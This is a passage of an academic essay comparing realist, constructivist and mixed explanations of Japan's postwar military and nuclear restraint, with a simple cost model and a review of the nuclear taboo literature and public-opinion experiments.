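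The Gulf War nonetheless fits her account poorly. Berger's argument implies that a shrewd free rider would have sent a token force. Japan instead raised taxes to give the coalition $13 billion, and Green describes the shock in Tokyo when foreigners dismissed this as "checkbook diplomacy" and Kuwait left Japan out of a newspaper advertisement thanking its liberators. A realist can say that the government misjudged how its allies would react. That explanation is plausible for one crisis, but it would be weak if Japan kept making the same mistake.

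### Wealth, probability and useful beliefs

Other realists agree that Japan's restraint was calculated but think the aim was to protect its industry and trade. Eric Heginbotham and Richard Samuels, in *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy* (1998), argue that states also compete for wealth and technology, and can regard the loss of an industry as a threat to their security. When military and economic goals conflict, a mercantile state may put the economy first. Unlike buck-passing, this explains why Japan developed many of its own weapons when it could have imported cheaper ones. A country that only wanted to save money on defence would have little reason to do so. A mercantile state would give up its restraint once arming helped its industries more than it hurt its trade.

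Tsuyoshi Kawasaki's *Postclassical Realism and Japanese Security Policy* (2001) focuses on how states judge danger. In Waltz's version of realism, states prepare for the worst case. Postclassical realists think that states weigh how likely an attack is and what preparing for it would cost. Japanese planners could judge a Soviet invasion possible but improbable, and keep their forces small to avoid alarming the neighbours. On this view, Japan would arm when its leaders came to think an attack likely, and a rival's new fleet would matter only if it changed that judgement.

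Green goes further than either and questions whether the norm exists. He calls it a useful ideology, which groups in Japanese politics and society use to advance their own interests, though his 2011 essay leaves the full argument to a sequel. Part of his evidence is that voters kept re-electing the party that built up the armed forces, while the combined vote share of the Socialists and Communists, who defended Article 9 most firmly, fell from 40.3% in 1958 to 23.1% in 1993. He jokes that the Japanese may have a "buck-passing norm" instead. He also notes that governments tolerated the passage of American nuclear weapons through Japan, despite the principle against allowing them in.

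The election results show that most voters cared about other things more than Article 9, but not that they cared nothing for it, and Green himself accepts that they did not desert the left over Article 9. Green may well be right that leaders exploited antimilitarism, but they could do so only because many other people sincerely believed in it. In the 1950s, Finance Minister Hayato Ikeda told the Americans that his government could never support a defence policy that might infringe the constitution. This could work as an excuse only if the Americans thought that Japanese voters or courts would object. Governments likewise had little reason to keep quiet about the American weapons unless they feared the public reaction.

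His comparison with other countries is less careful. He argues that Israel, South Korea and Italy also limited their ability to project power abroad, presumably without an antimilitarist norm. But Israel has fought several wars with its neighbours and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so it is an odd country to compare with Japan.

### When calculation should end restraint

These versions all predict that an actor that holds back out of interest will stop doing so when the threat rises, when its protector becomes unreliable, or when it no longer gains anything by abstaining. Public feeling may delay the change or affect how leaders present it, but will not prevent it.

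The conditions carry different weight in different versions of realism. For a buck-passer, a greater threat is not enough to end restraint if an ally meets it, so Japan should respond most when China grows stronger and the United States looks unwilling to keep up. For a mercantile state, the balance of trade matters more than the balance of power. If restraint depends on the level of threat, realists should also expect a government that arms in a dangerous decade to spend somewhat less on arms in a safe one.

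The prediction could fail in two ways. Japan might relax its limits even though neither the threat nor its doubts about the United States had grown and nothing else had made restraint less advantageous. Or the threat and the doubts might both grow for many years while Japan kept its limits in place. The second failure is hard to establish, because a realist can always reply that public opinion has only delayed the response. That reply is reasonable for a delay of five years, but a realist who still makes it after thirty has conceded most of what the two schools disagree about.

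### Waltz and the missing bomb

Waltz forecast in 1993 that Japan would acquire nuclear weapons, but more than thirty years later it has not done so. *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* named Japan as one of three likely new great powers, along with China and either Germany or a West European state. About two decades before Waltz, the strategist Herman Kahn had also predicted that Japan would acquire nuclear weapons.

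Waltz repeated the forecast in 2000 in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*. He reasoned that a country with a great power's economy has interests all over the world and is vulnerable if it lacks weapons that its rivals have. Japan lived beside nuclear powers and had growing reasons to doubt American protection. He called it "a structural anomaly" for such a country to decline great-power status, and he expected the choice to be hard to sustain. He thought Japan's inhibitions about nuclear weapons came from the Second World War and would end as memories of the war faded.

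He also admitted that realists are better at predicting what will happen than when. That alone would make the forecast impossible to refute, but his remark about memory gives it a rough date. Someone who was ten when the war ended is now about ninety-one, so by his reasoning the inhibition should have disappeared or nearly disappeared. If it survives among people born decades later, then schools, families and politicians have passed it on, much as constructivists say they do.

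The American guarantee offers a better defence of Waltz's theory. Waltz reported that Japanese officials had said Japan would build nuclear weapons once it no longer trusted American protection. *Japan Is Destined to Have Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion article in The National Interest, says Prime Minister Sato eventually tied his non-nuclear principles to confidence in that protection. On this reading, Waltz was right about how states behave but misjudged how long the guarantee would last. This defence is legitimate because anyone can check, without looking at Japan's nuclear policy, whether the treaty is in force and American troops are still in Japan. But it requires giving up his broader claim that great economic powers soon acquire great-power weapons.

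The realist account has difficulty when a guarantee stays in force but the people it protects stop believing in it. By Waltz's own account, the Japanese had increasing doubts about the American nuclear deterrent from the 1970s, and Carter's plans for Korea made them worse. Japan responded with conventional arms and closer ties to the United States. It would be circular for a realist to reply that the doubts were never serious enough if the only sign of serious doubt is a Japanese bomb, just as it is circular to infer a norm from the bomb's absence.

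South Korea, like Japan, relied on American protection. In the early 1970s it began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops, then gave it up under American pressure. This supports the realist view that doubt about American protection can be enough to lead an ally to seek a bomb, but it also makes Japan's restraint in the same decade more striking. Realists can answer that South Korea faced an enemy army across a land border, while Japan had the sea. They can add that a bomb might have made Japan less safe, since a small new arsenal on crowded islands close to China would be vulnerable to attack, and building it could end the American protection Japan still had. These are good reasons, but each one added after the event makes the theory harder to refute.

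Realists have better evidence in Japan's decision to keep the potential to make nuclear weapons. A secret 1969 Foreign Ministry report, quoted by Waltz, recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons "for the time being" but preserve the economic and technical potential to make them. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, argues that Japan has used this potential since the 1960s to press the United States for firmer guarantees and to insure itself against abandonment. Samuels and Schoff call the policy "hedged dependence"; they do not expect a Japanese bomb but do not rule one out. A country that held back only because it thought nuclear weapons were wrong would have no reason to keep the option open deliberately. This evidence is inconclusive, because Japan also wanted reactors and plutonium for energy, and one ministry's report does not represent the view of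 the whole country.

Waltz writes that staying just short of a bomb protects Japan without unduly alarming its neighbours. If so, Japan had little need to go further, which weakens his forecast, and his argument can explain a Japanese bomb as easily as its absence. To make a real prediction, a realist has to commit to a claim such as "Japan will not build nuclear weapons while the treaty stands, American forces remain and Washington keeps reaffirming its protection, but it will start within a few years if that protection plainly ends." The first part has held so far, but a constructivist would have predicted it too. The accounts could differ on the second part, which remains untested because the United States has never withdrawn its protection.

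## Mixed accounts: norms that rest on interests

Japan's alliance with the United States has lasted about as long as its antimilitarism, so it is hard to tell which explains its restraint. The political scientists Akitoshi Miyashita and Yasuhiro Izumikawa think scholars should not have to choose. Miyashita argues that antimilitarism constrained governments, but that it arose and lasted because Japan was safe and prosperous under American protection. Izumikawa argues that antimilitarism was never a single norm, and that part of it was always a calculation about the alliance.

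### A norm that grew stronger in peacetime

Miyashita finds in opinion polls that Japanese antimilitarism was weaker just after the war than it was later. If memories of the war had produced it, we would expect it to have been strongest at first and then to have faded. In the early 1950s more Japanese supported rearmament than opposed it, and more wanted to revise the constitution than to keep it. Opponents of rearmament took the lead only after Japan had set up the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Most people opposed nuclear weapons throughout, but the share in favour was more than twice as high in 1955 as in 1981.

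Miyashita's main explanation is fear. Communists had won the civil war in China in 1949, North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and Japan had no army. Many Japanese could not tell whether American bases would bring them peace or war. Support for rearmament rose after the Korean War began and fell after the truce of 1953. In later polls most people wanted to keep the armed forces as they were, but those who wanted larger forces outnumbered those who wanted smaller ones in the late 1960s and again around 1980, when many Japanese worried that the United States might abandon them. Miyashita concludes that "when security was scarce, norms grew less pacifist".

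Part of the trend may come from changes in what answers to the poll questions meant. In 1951 a person who favoured rearmament wanted Japan to have some armed forces. By 1957 Japan had them, and someone who answered "no" might have thought they were large enough. The question about the constitution has a similar problem. Once governments had read Article 9 as allowing armed forces, people who wanted an army had less reason to change the text. The early polls are also weaker evidence against Berger and Katzenstein than against a simple explanation based on war memories, because both say that politicians still disagreed about the lessons of the war until about 1960.

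The 1981 figure counts against Miyashita's argument. He says the Japanese felt insecure then, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and President Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea. More of them wanted to enlarge the armed forces than to cut them, yet support for nuclear weapons was less than half its 1955 level. Fear seems to have increased demand for conventional forces without reviving demand for a bomb. Miyashita could reply that the American guarantee was better established by 1981, but he also describes this as a period when people feared losing it.

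Polls also measure opinion, not internalisation, since someone who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong and someone who thinks they waste money give a pollster the same answer. Miyashita offers party politics as a second explanation, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of fear. After the crisis of 1960, the Liberal Democrats stopped making security a central issue and concentrated on economic growth. Within about ten years, the threat had eased, the parties had stopped fighting over defence and incomes were rising. Any of these changes could have made people more content with a small army.

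Oren (2023), in *Explaining Japan's threat perception*, rejects even the premise that Japan perceived little threat in the early Cold War. He attributes Japanese leaders' perceptions partly to psychology, including a bias towards judgements that suited the strategy they preferred. If he is right, the sense of security was partly a result of the policy it is supposed to explain, because leaders who wanted a small army had a motive to believe that one was enough.

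### Pacifists in office

Miyashita also looks at two parties that gave up pacifist positions when they entered government. The Japan Socialist Party, the largest opposition party of the Cold War, wanted to end the treaty with the United States, disband the Self-Defense Forces and make Japan neutral and unarmed. In 1993 it joined a coalition that had agreed to leave foreign and defence policy unchanged. The following year its leader, Tomiichi Murayama, became prime minister in a new coalition with the Liberal Democrats, the Socialists' old rivals. Murayama soon told the lower house that the armed forces were constitutional and the alliance indispensable. The next day he told the upper house that he was giving up unarmed neutrality. By 2001 the party was back in opposition and again called for an end to the treaty and for smaller forces.

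Komeito, a party founded in 1964 with the support of a Buddhist organisation, once opposed rearmament and hoped to end the treaty eventually. After it entered a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, it supported closer military ties with the United States. The government needed its votes to pass the laws that sent Japanese forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq.

Miyashita infers that the Socialists were able to be pacifist because they were so far from power. This is convincing about the party's leaders, who dropped a position they had held for decades when it kept them from office, and took it up again after they had lost office.

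Murayama's reversal is weaker evidence about the country. His party's seats in the lower house fell from 136 to 70 in 1993, before the reversal, and to 15 in 1996, after it. Pacifist voters may have been punishing a betrayal in 1996, but the party was already in decline, and Japan had changed its voting system between the two elections. A party also doesn't have to govern to enforce a norm. For most of the Cold War, the Socialists and other opposition parties held enough seats to block any revision of Article 9, so their pacifism constrained the government even if they could maintain it only because they were in opposition.

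### From excuse to conviction

Interests may explain how a norm began without explaining why it lasts. Kim (2024), in *Japan's Militarization*, argues that a policy adopted for its advantages can become a norm once officials build it into their habits and institutions. Prime Minister Yoshida used Article 9 as an excuse to resist American demands for rearmament while Japan rebuilt its economy. But Article 9 became central to how the Japanese saw their country, and later leaders had to respect it whether or not they believed in it.

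The rule that Japan's forces exist only for defence developed in a similar way. The head of the Defense Agency probably introduced it in a Diet debate in 1955. The government made it the main principle of its first defence white paper in 1970 and still endorsed it in the defence guidelines of 2018, but in that time governments kept widening what they counted as defence. Their continued use of the rule's language therefore shows that leaders felt obliged to use it, but not that the rule limited them as much in 2018 as in 1970.

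Kim and Miyashita differ most over what happens once restraint no longer serves a state's interests. Miyashita would expect the norm to weaken, though he does not say how quickly. On Kim's account, it could last much longer because officials and voters would by then value it for its own sake. This resembles March and Olsen's idea that calculation can turn into rule-following over time. The evidence would favour Miyashita if the norm weakened within a few years of losing its material support, and Kim if it lasted another generation.

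Kim also criticises Miyashita for treating "pacifism" and "antimilitarism" as the same thing. Pacifists reject force even in self-defence. In Kim's view, most Japanese instead feared that their own army might dominate politics again, as it had in the 1930s. That would explain why people who distrusted the Self-Defense Forces could welcome their help after disasters and accept protection from American troops, since neither gave Japanese officers more power at home.

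### Three forces in place of one

Izumikawa (2010), in *Explaining Japanese Antimilitarism*, takes this kind of distinction further by dividing antimilitarism into three forces. Two are norms: pacifism, a moral objection to military force, and antitraditionalism, a distrust of leaders who seem to want the prewar order back. The third, fear of entrapment, belongs to realism because it is a judgement about what an ally might do and how that would harm Japan. Izumikawa applies the scheme to the treaty revision of 1960, the Vietnam War years, military cooperation during détente (the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s), and the government of Junichiro Koizumi from 2001 to 2006.

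**The treaty revision of 1960.** According to *Japan at a Historical Inflection Point*, the new treaty obliged the United States to consult Japan before using its bases there for combat beyond the defence of Japan, and Japanese officials understood this as a right of veto. On paper, the treaty made entrapment less likely, yet it provoked what *A volatile external environment* calls the largest protests in Japan's modern history. The protests are puzzling if fear of entrapment was their only cause.

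Much of the anger concerned the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi. He had served in the wartime cabinet, and the Americans had held him as a suspected war criminal. They released him on Christmas Eve 1948. The Nation's *The Protests That Made and Unmade Japan's Postwar Left* recounts that they were then trying to make Japan a bulwark against communism. As prime minister, Kishi proposed to increase and centralise the powers of the police. Willamette University's *AMPO*, a history of the treaty crisis, likens the wording to that of the Peace Preservation Law of 1925, which prewar governments had used to suppress the left. The main union federation called a general strike, three ministers resigned, and Kishi withdrew the proposal. Then, in May 1960, he had opposition lawmakers physically removed from the Diet and forced the treaty through, an episode central to *Japan's Streets of Rage* (2020).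 People who already suspected him of wanting the old order back must have seen this as proof.

The aftermath suggests that antitraditionalism was the strongest of the three forces. Kishi resigned, and his successor, Hayato Ikeda, adopted what he called a "low posture" and gave up Kishi's effort to revise the constitution. The treaty stayed in force, but the protests died down and the Liberal Democrats won the election that November. A new prime minister would not have satisfied people who objected to the alliance itself, although some protesters may have gone home because they had lost. Fear of entrapment probably contributed to the protests too, since the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May and U-2s also flew from a base near Tokyo.

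Entrapment was a more concrete danger during the Vietnam War. American bases in Japan supported the war effort, and bombers flew missions from Okinawa, which was still under American rule. Japan sent no troops. Miyashita's polls show that in the late 1960s more people wanted to enlarge the Self-Defense Forces than to shrink them. That would be odd if pacifism were the main influence, but it is consistent with a public that wanted protection for Japan and no part in an American war. Moral objections still mattered, since many opponents of the war thought it was wrong as well as dangerous. Japan's conduct does not show which belief had more influence.

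**Cooperation during détente.** Japan and the United States cooperated more closely on defence after superpower tension fell in the early 1970s and the Americans left Vietnam. The two governments set up a committee on military cooperation in 1976 and adopted their first guidelines for joint defence planning two years later. If Japan cooperated only in response to threats, it should have cooperated less. Fear of entrapment could explain the closer ties, because the United States was less likely to draw Japan into a war once it was no longer fighting one nearby. It would also explain why Japan's ruling party waited until some years after Vietnam to agree to them, a delay that Berger attributes to the slow pace of cultural change.

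Lind's buck-passing account attributes the same decisions to Soviet naval growth and American cutbacks. The 1976 committee came after the American withdrawal from Vietnam but during détente, so its timing doesn't rule out either explanation. Evidence of what Japanese officials feared at the time would help to decide between the two. If they worried mainly that the United States would abandon them, Lind's explanation is better.

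Koizumi's government sent ships to the Indian Ocean to support the American campaign in Afghanistan, and later sent troops to Iraq. Akimoto (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Japan's Changing Security Identity*, notes that Japan also passed laws for responding to an armed attack, an area where Prime Minister Fukuda had largely failed in 1978. In an April 2003 poll by the newspaper *Yomiuri*, 67% of respondents wanted Japan to play a more active part in international security and 54% wanted to revise the constitution. All three forces seem to have been weaker than in 1960. The troops supplied water and built roads, and could use their weapons only to protect themselves. These limits partly met the pacifist objection and reduced the danger of being drawn into combat. Kim argues that after the Cold War the public also came to trust the armed forces more and no longer saw every new task as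 a step back towards military rule.

Iraq fits this account less easily, because the United States had chosen that war, and people who fear entrapment want to avoid exactly such wars. North Korea's missile tests may have persuaded voters that losing American goodwill was the greater risk, but this explanation weighs one fear against another, and nobody had measured either beforehand. Koizumi's visits to Yasukuni, a Tokyo shrine whose honoured dead include convicted war criminals, also fit less easily. He went every year he was in office. Either voters distrusted the old right less than in Kishi's time, or they did not think Koizumi belonged to it.

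The episodes suggest why closer military ties with the United States could cause a revolt in 1960 but much less trouble later. In 1960 a man whom many voters associated with the wartime government was pushing the treaty through by force. In 1978 the Americans were at peace in Asia and the left had lost much of its support. Under Koizumi the missions were tightly limited and the public trusted the soldiers more.

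### What would end each kind of restraint

If antimilitarism is three forces rather than one norm, each can fail separately and for a different reason, so the main question about the future is not just how strong one norm is.

| Force | What people object to | What would weaken it | What need not weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifism | Military force as such | A belief that force can serve peace | A change of prime minister |
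| Antitraditionalism | More power for leaders who seem to want the prewar order back | Trust in the armed forces, or a leader with no ties to the old right | A more dangerous neighbour |
| Fear of entrapment | Fighting an ally's war | An ally at peace, or an attack on Japan itself | Fading memories of 1945 |

Suppose a war over Taiwan became more likely. If the Japanese saw it as a contest between the United States and China, fear of entrapment would give them more reason to keep their distance, whereas most other realist accounts predict that a growing danger weakens restraint. But if the Japanese expected China to attack them too, it would no longer be only an ally's war, and that fear would restrain them much less. The forecast therefore depends on whom they expect China to attack as well as on how strong China is.

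Pacifism could stop restraining the use of force while still appealing to the public. Machida (2025), in *"Peace" or National Interest?*, tested this with an online survey experiment about Japan's 2015 security laws. When the survey presented the laws as a contribution to peace, respondents became more willing to support the use of force. An appeal to the national interest had no significant effect. This suggests that a prime minister who wants to relax a limit may gain more by invoking pacifism than by attacking it. Shinzo Abe did this in 2015 when he defended the laws as a "proactive contribution to peace". The result for the national interest appeal does not show that the Japanese ignore their interests, because many may have considered them before they read the question.

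Antitraditionalism may be weakening. Sanseitō, a nationalist party, wants to turn the Self-Defense Forces into a formal military, bring back military courts and promote moral education. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Sanseitō, Moral Education, and the Future of Japan's Civil–Military Relations*, people long considered it unacceptable to promote moral education because prewar schools had used it to teach loyalty and obedience. University of California Press' *The Changing Landscape of Japanese Security Policy* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the younger generation support Sanae Takaichi, the conservative who became prime minister in October 2025. Young voters can like a conservative prime minister for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence of how they view the prewar order. But if they do not associate conservative leaders with that order, a policy that drew street protests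 against Kishi may now meet little resistance.

### The cost of extra causes

Dividing the norm leaves Izumikawa open to the complaint that he is explaining events after the fact. If each of his three forces can be either strong or weak, there are eight possible combinations, and he has only four episodes to explain. For example, the main sign that distrust of the old right had faded by the time of Koizumi's government is that the public accepted his policies, which is the outcome the fading is supposed to explain.

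Izumikawa defends his approach as analytical eclecticism, the mixing of schools of thought that Katzenstein and Okawara had recommended. According to Akimoto, Katzenstein wrote in 2008 that eclectic work could combine tests of rival explanations, synthetic accounts and historical narrative. Miyashita complains that Katzenstein never fully explained how power, interest and identity fit together.

In Akimoto's own work, the method becomes very permissive. He describes Japan as a pacifist state, a UN peacekeeper, a normal state and an American ally, and assigns each description to a different theory. If Japan refuses to fight, it is acting as a pacifist state, and if it helps the Americans, it is acting as an ally. He even counts Lind's article on buck-passing as eclectic, although she wrote it to show that one explanation was better than the other. *Tom Phuong Le's Japan's Aging Peace* (McClean,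 Dickson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a book that adds material constraints on Japan's military to the list of causes, which makes the theory even harder to refute.

Miyashita and Izumikawa avoid the worst of this because they say how their causes are related, though their accounts conflict. For Miyashita, interests support the whole norm, so the end of American protection should in time weaken all of Japan's antimilitarism. If Izumikawa's three forces are separate, losing that protection would remove the fear of being dragged into American wars, but pacifism and distrust of the old right could survive. The accounts also lead to different predictions for a case in which American protection continued while China grew more threatening. Miyashita would expect pacifism to decline fairly generally. With three separate forces, resistance should depend on who proposes a policy and whose war it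 might involve, so the same voters could accept new missiles to defend Japan and still refuse to send troops to fight beside the Americans.

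## How to tell a norm from a calculation when both produce restraint

Berger, Lind and Miyashita can all explain why Japan goes without nuclear weapons, so another year of abstention does little to favour one explanation over another. More useful evidence comes from what happens to the restraint when circumstances change, and from how the people in charge behave while it lasts.

### A simple model

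The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let V be the value of a capability to an actor. Let S be the strategic cost of acquiring it, such as lost allies, lost trade or a new arms race. Let N be the normative cost, meaning how much the actor minds breaking the norm apart from any punishment. The actor abstains as long as

V < S + N

In pure realism, N is zero. If others would punish the actor for breaking a norm, that punishment belongs in S, so an actor who does not share the norm may still have to take it into account.

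Suppose V starts at 50 and grows by 20% a year, reaching 50 × 1.2^t after t years. If S and N stay fixed, restraint ends after ln((S + N)/50) / ln 1.2 years. In the table, a "calculator" is an actor with no normative cost (N = 0), and a "norm-holder" starts with N = 40.

| Actor and circumstances | S | N | Restraint ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 80 | 0 | 2.6 years |
| Norm-holder | 80 | 40 | 4.8 years |
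| Calculator, rival acquires the capability after one year | 80, then 50 | 0 | 1 year |
| Norm-holder, rival acquires the capability after one year | 80, then 50 | 40 | 3.2 years |
| Norm-holder whose norm weakens | 80 | 40, falling by 10 a year | 3.1 years |

The rival's move reduces S because abstaining can no longer prevent an arms race. V has reached 60 by then, so the calculator stops abstaining at once. The norm-holder keeps abstaining until V reaches 90, more than two years after the rival moved.

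When V keeps growing, a norm of this kind only delays the reversal, and the delay is shorter when V grows faster. An N of 40 adds 2.2 years at 20% growth but more than eight years at 5%. If V levelled off at 100, only the calculator would reverse.

The weakening norm resembles Miyashita's account, in which insecurity makes people less pacifist. The date of a reversal is poor evidence by itself, because a calculating actor with an S of 88 would also hold out for 3.1 years. Telling the two apart would require independent evidence of what each stood to lose.

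Some norms do not fit the formula because they keep the actor from considering the option at all. Nobody adds up V, so the actor would still abstain after ten years, when V would be about 310. This restraint ends when decision-makers who do not hold the norm take over, or when someone reinterprets it, as Japanese governments did when they decided that Article 9 allowed armed forces. When it ends therefore depends more on elections, appointments and legal opinions than on threats. The change may also be abrupt, because the new decision-makers would be considering a capability that had already been worth having for years.

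### Six tests

The model suggests what to look for in a real case. None of these tests is reliable alone.

1. Did restraint cost the actor anything? If V was greater than S, a calculator would already have reversed. But an observer has to estimate both without looking at what the actor did, and with hindsight it is easy to think a weapon more useful than it seemed to the people who would have had to use it. Calculators also make mistakes.
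2. Does the actor behave the same way in private as in public? An actor who abstains to please an audience should relax when nobody is watching, as Japanese governments did when they secretly tolerated port calls by American ships carrying nuclear weapons. Private records can mislead too. Officials write memos for colleagues, who may take a practical objection more seriously than a moral one.
3. What does the actor do when a rival breaks the norm? A calculator who was abstaining to avoid a race will follow quickly. But the breach may also raise V, by enough to outweigh even a strong norm. And some norms permit retaliation in kind, so an actor can follow the rival and the norm at the same time.
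4. Has the actor ever studied the option? A calculator needs to know what it is giving up, while people who find an option unthinkable do not commission reports on it. However, nobody studies a plainly useless option either, and military staffs draw up plans for many things that their leaders would never order.
5. What reasons does the actor give when it reverses? A calculator can point to a new threat or a lower cost. A norm-holder has to explain why the norm allows the new conduct, or admit to breaking it. But leaders choose their public reasons to persuade people, and appeals to peace worked in Machida's experiment.
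6. Does the actor show guilt, hide what it did or go to great lengths to justify it? Any of these suggests that a norm exists, but perhaps only in other people. Political Violence at Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* describes how General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Officials like Groves feared that public outrage would make the weapons unusable, which is a practical worry and no sign of guilt.

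### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Scholars have looked hardest for this kind of evidence in the case of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint, because nuclear states have fought, and sometimes lost, wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a taboo, an especially forceful kind of norm, is a necessary part of the explanation.

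Tannenwald compares American decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. If only material interests mattered, officials should have discussed just escalation, targets and the supply of bombs. If there was a taboo, some of them should have mentioned it. She calls the taboo instrumental if officials saw it as a constraint that other people's feelings imposed on them, and substantive if they thought using the bomb was simply wrong. In the model, an instrumental taboo is part of S and a substantive one is N.

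In 1945 there was no taboo of either kind. American leaders assumed that they would use the bomb once it was ready, and the few officials with doubts had to make the case against it. By the Korean War, officials saw the bomb as a special kind of weapon. A State Department official warned in 1950 that it had "the status of a peculiar monster". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also objected on military grounds, because they had few bombs to spare and saw few useful targets in Korea.

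Officers disagreed about the targets, though. Those who wanted to use the bomb tended to find plenty, while those who opposed it found hardly any. Tannenwald suspects that dislike of the weapon affected their military judgement. But some officers may have opposed using the bomb because they saw nothing worth hitting. If Tannenwald is right, the model is too simple, because it treats V and N as separate, whereas here the norm would have lowered people's estimates of V.

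The best private evidence comes from 1953. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles complained at the same meeting that the country was spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use". The government kept part of Dulles's remarks secret until 1996. Neither man was trying to impress the public, and both wanted to end the taboo, so they had no reason to invent it. But they were describing a norm that other people held, and it affected them only through S. S may not have been high enough to stop them. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed. The Chinese agreed to terms within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

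Vietnam is a better test of whether restraint meant giving up a military advantage, because the United States lost the war. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. In his view, fear of nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them. But civilian leaders worried that nuclear attacks would bring China into the war, which the Joint Chiefs thought much less likely. A realist can explain American restraint fairly well if the civilians' estimate of that danger is used, but hardly at all if the Joint Chiefs' estimate is used.

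Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came close to running an experiment on this question. In 1965 he described to State Department planners several imaginary weapons that used a nuclear explosion to launch metal projectiles or conventional explosives. One design would have only conventional effects on the target, and in another the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners were interested in the engineering but unanimously opposed the weapons. Cohen had removed much of what made nuclear weapons horrible, yet the planners still objected, as one would expect if they opposed nuclear weapons as a category and not because of the damage. However, the story comes from Cohen, who resented the taboo, and the planners may have feared how Moscow or the newspapers would react to any nuclear explosion in a war.

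There were few official studies of nuclear options under Johnson. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces had surrounded American marines at Khe Sanh, the American commander, General William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study them. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak, which suggests concern about the public more than conscience. That March, elder statesmen advising Johnson on the war concluded that using atomic weapons was "unthinkable", apparently without discussing it. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, insisted many years later that he and his colleagues had thought nuclear use wrong, and that world opinion had "nothing whatever to do with" it. Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible, given how much opinion influenced the rest of the war. But McNamara had already said in 1964 that he could not imagine considering nuclear weapons in Vietnam,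 so he did not make up his objection afterwards.

President Nixon had no such inhibition. His staff's plans for a massive attack on North Vietnam in 1969 included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railway lines. Nixon cancelled the attack after huge protests that October, and his chief of staff apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might then lose the next election. Nuclear use had been close to unthinkable under Johnson, but a year later it was open to calculation because different people were in office.

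As the United States prepared for the Gulf War in December 1990, President Bush privately decided that it would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, but his officials let Iraq think that it might. This counts against the idea that leaders abstain from nuclear use only for show. It is weaker evidence that they gave anything up, because the United States expected to win with conventional forces. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the taboo had discouraged reliance on nuclear weapons. That may be true, but by that reasoning she could count almost any material reason for restraint as an effect of the norm.

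### Taboo or tradition

T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. Most people do not weigh the merits of incest or cannibalism, but nuclear states announce when they would use their weapons, and international law does not explicitly forbid their use. He prefers to call non-use a tradition, a practice that states have kept up for so long that they feel some obligation to continue it.

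Paul attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons mainly to reputation. A state that used them against an enemy without them would badly damage its image, signal bad intentions and set a dangerous precedent. He treats the norm as a secondary cause that grew stronger as the years of non-use accumulated. He also calls the tradition partly invented, because it helped the United States and the Soviet Union persuade other states not to build nuclear weapons. Tannenwald acknowledged in 2005 that realists could go further and say that any such tradition simply reflects the interests of the strongest nuclear states.

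Paul and Tannenwald disagree less than their terms suggest. Paul combines the logic of consequences with the logic of appropriateness, and Tannenwald accepts that Eisenhower and Nixon held back because of other people's views. They differ mainly over how much N contributed once the tradition was established. The ideal evidence would be a leader who could have used a nuclear weapon in secret and chose not to, but nobody can hide a nuclear explosion, so reputation is always at stake. Tannenwald herself sees little reason to think that Nixon would have held back if he could have kept nuclear use secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. Nixon's record supports Paul, while Cohen's story and McNamara's remarks support Tannenwald for the years just before. Because no state has broken the tradition, there is no evidence about how others would respond to a breach or how the government responsible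 would justify it.

### Asking the public

In survey experiments, researchers can vary how useful a nuclear strike would be, which historians cannot do. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Someone who finds nuclear use unthinkable should refuse it however useful it is.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) varied how much better a nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one at destroying an important target. Americans' support for a nuclear strike rose dramatically as that advantage grew. Most of those who opposed the strike seemed to fear a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is a strategic concern. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the features of a taboo.

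*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, three nationally representative groups of American adults read a mock news report in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. One group read that a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 civilians, another that a nuclear weapon would kill 2 million, and the third that conventional bombs would kill 100,000. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience at Harvard that 60% supported the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 and almost 60% approved of the one that would kill 2 million.

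These figures measure approval of a president's decision, and people can approve of a strike they would not have chosen. According to an article in War on the Rocks, respondents who chose for themselves preferred either of the attacks that killed 100,000 to the ground war, but not the one that killed 2 million. Some of the approval was therefore probably deference to a wartime president, though a public that held a real taboo would not defer so easily.

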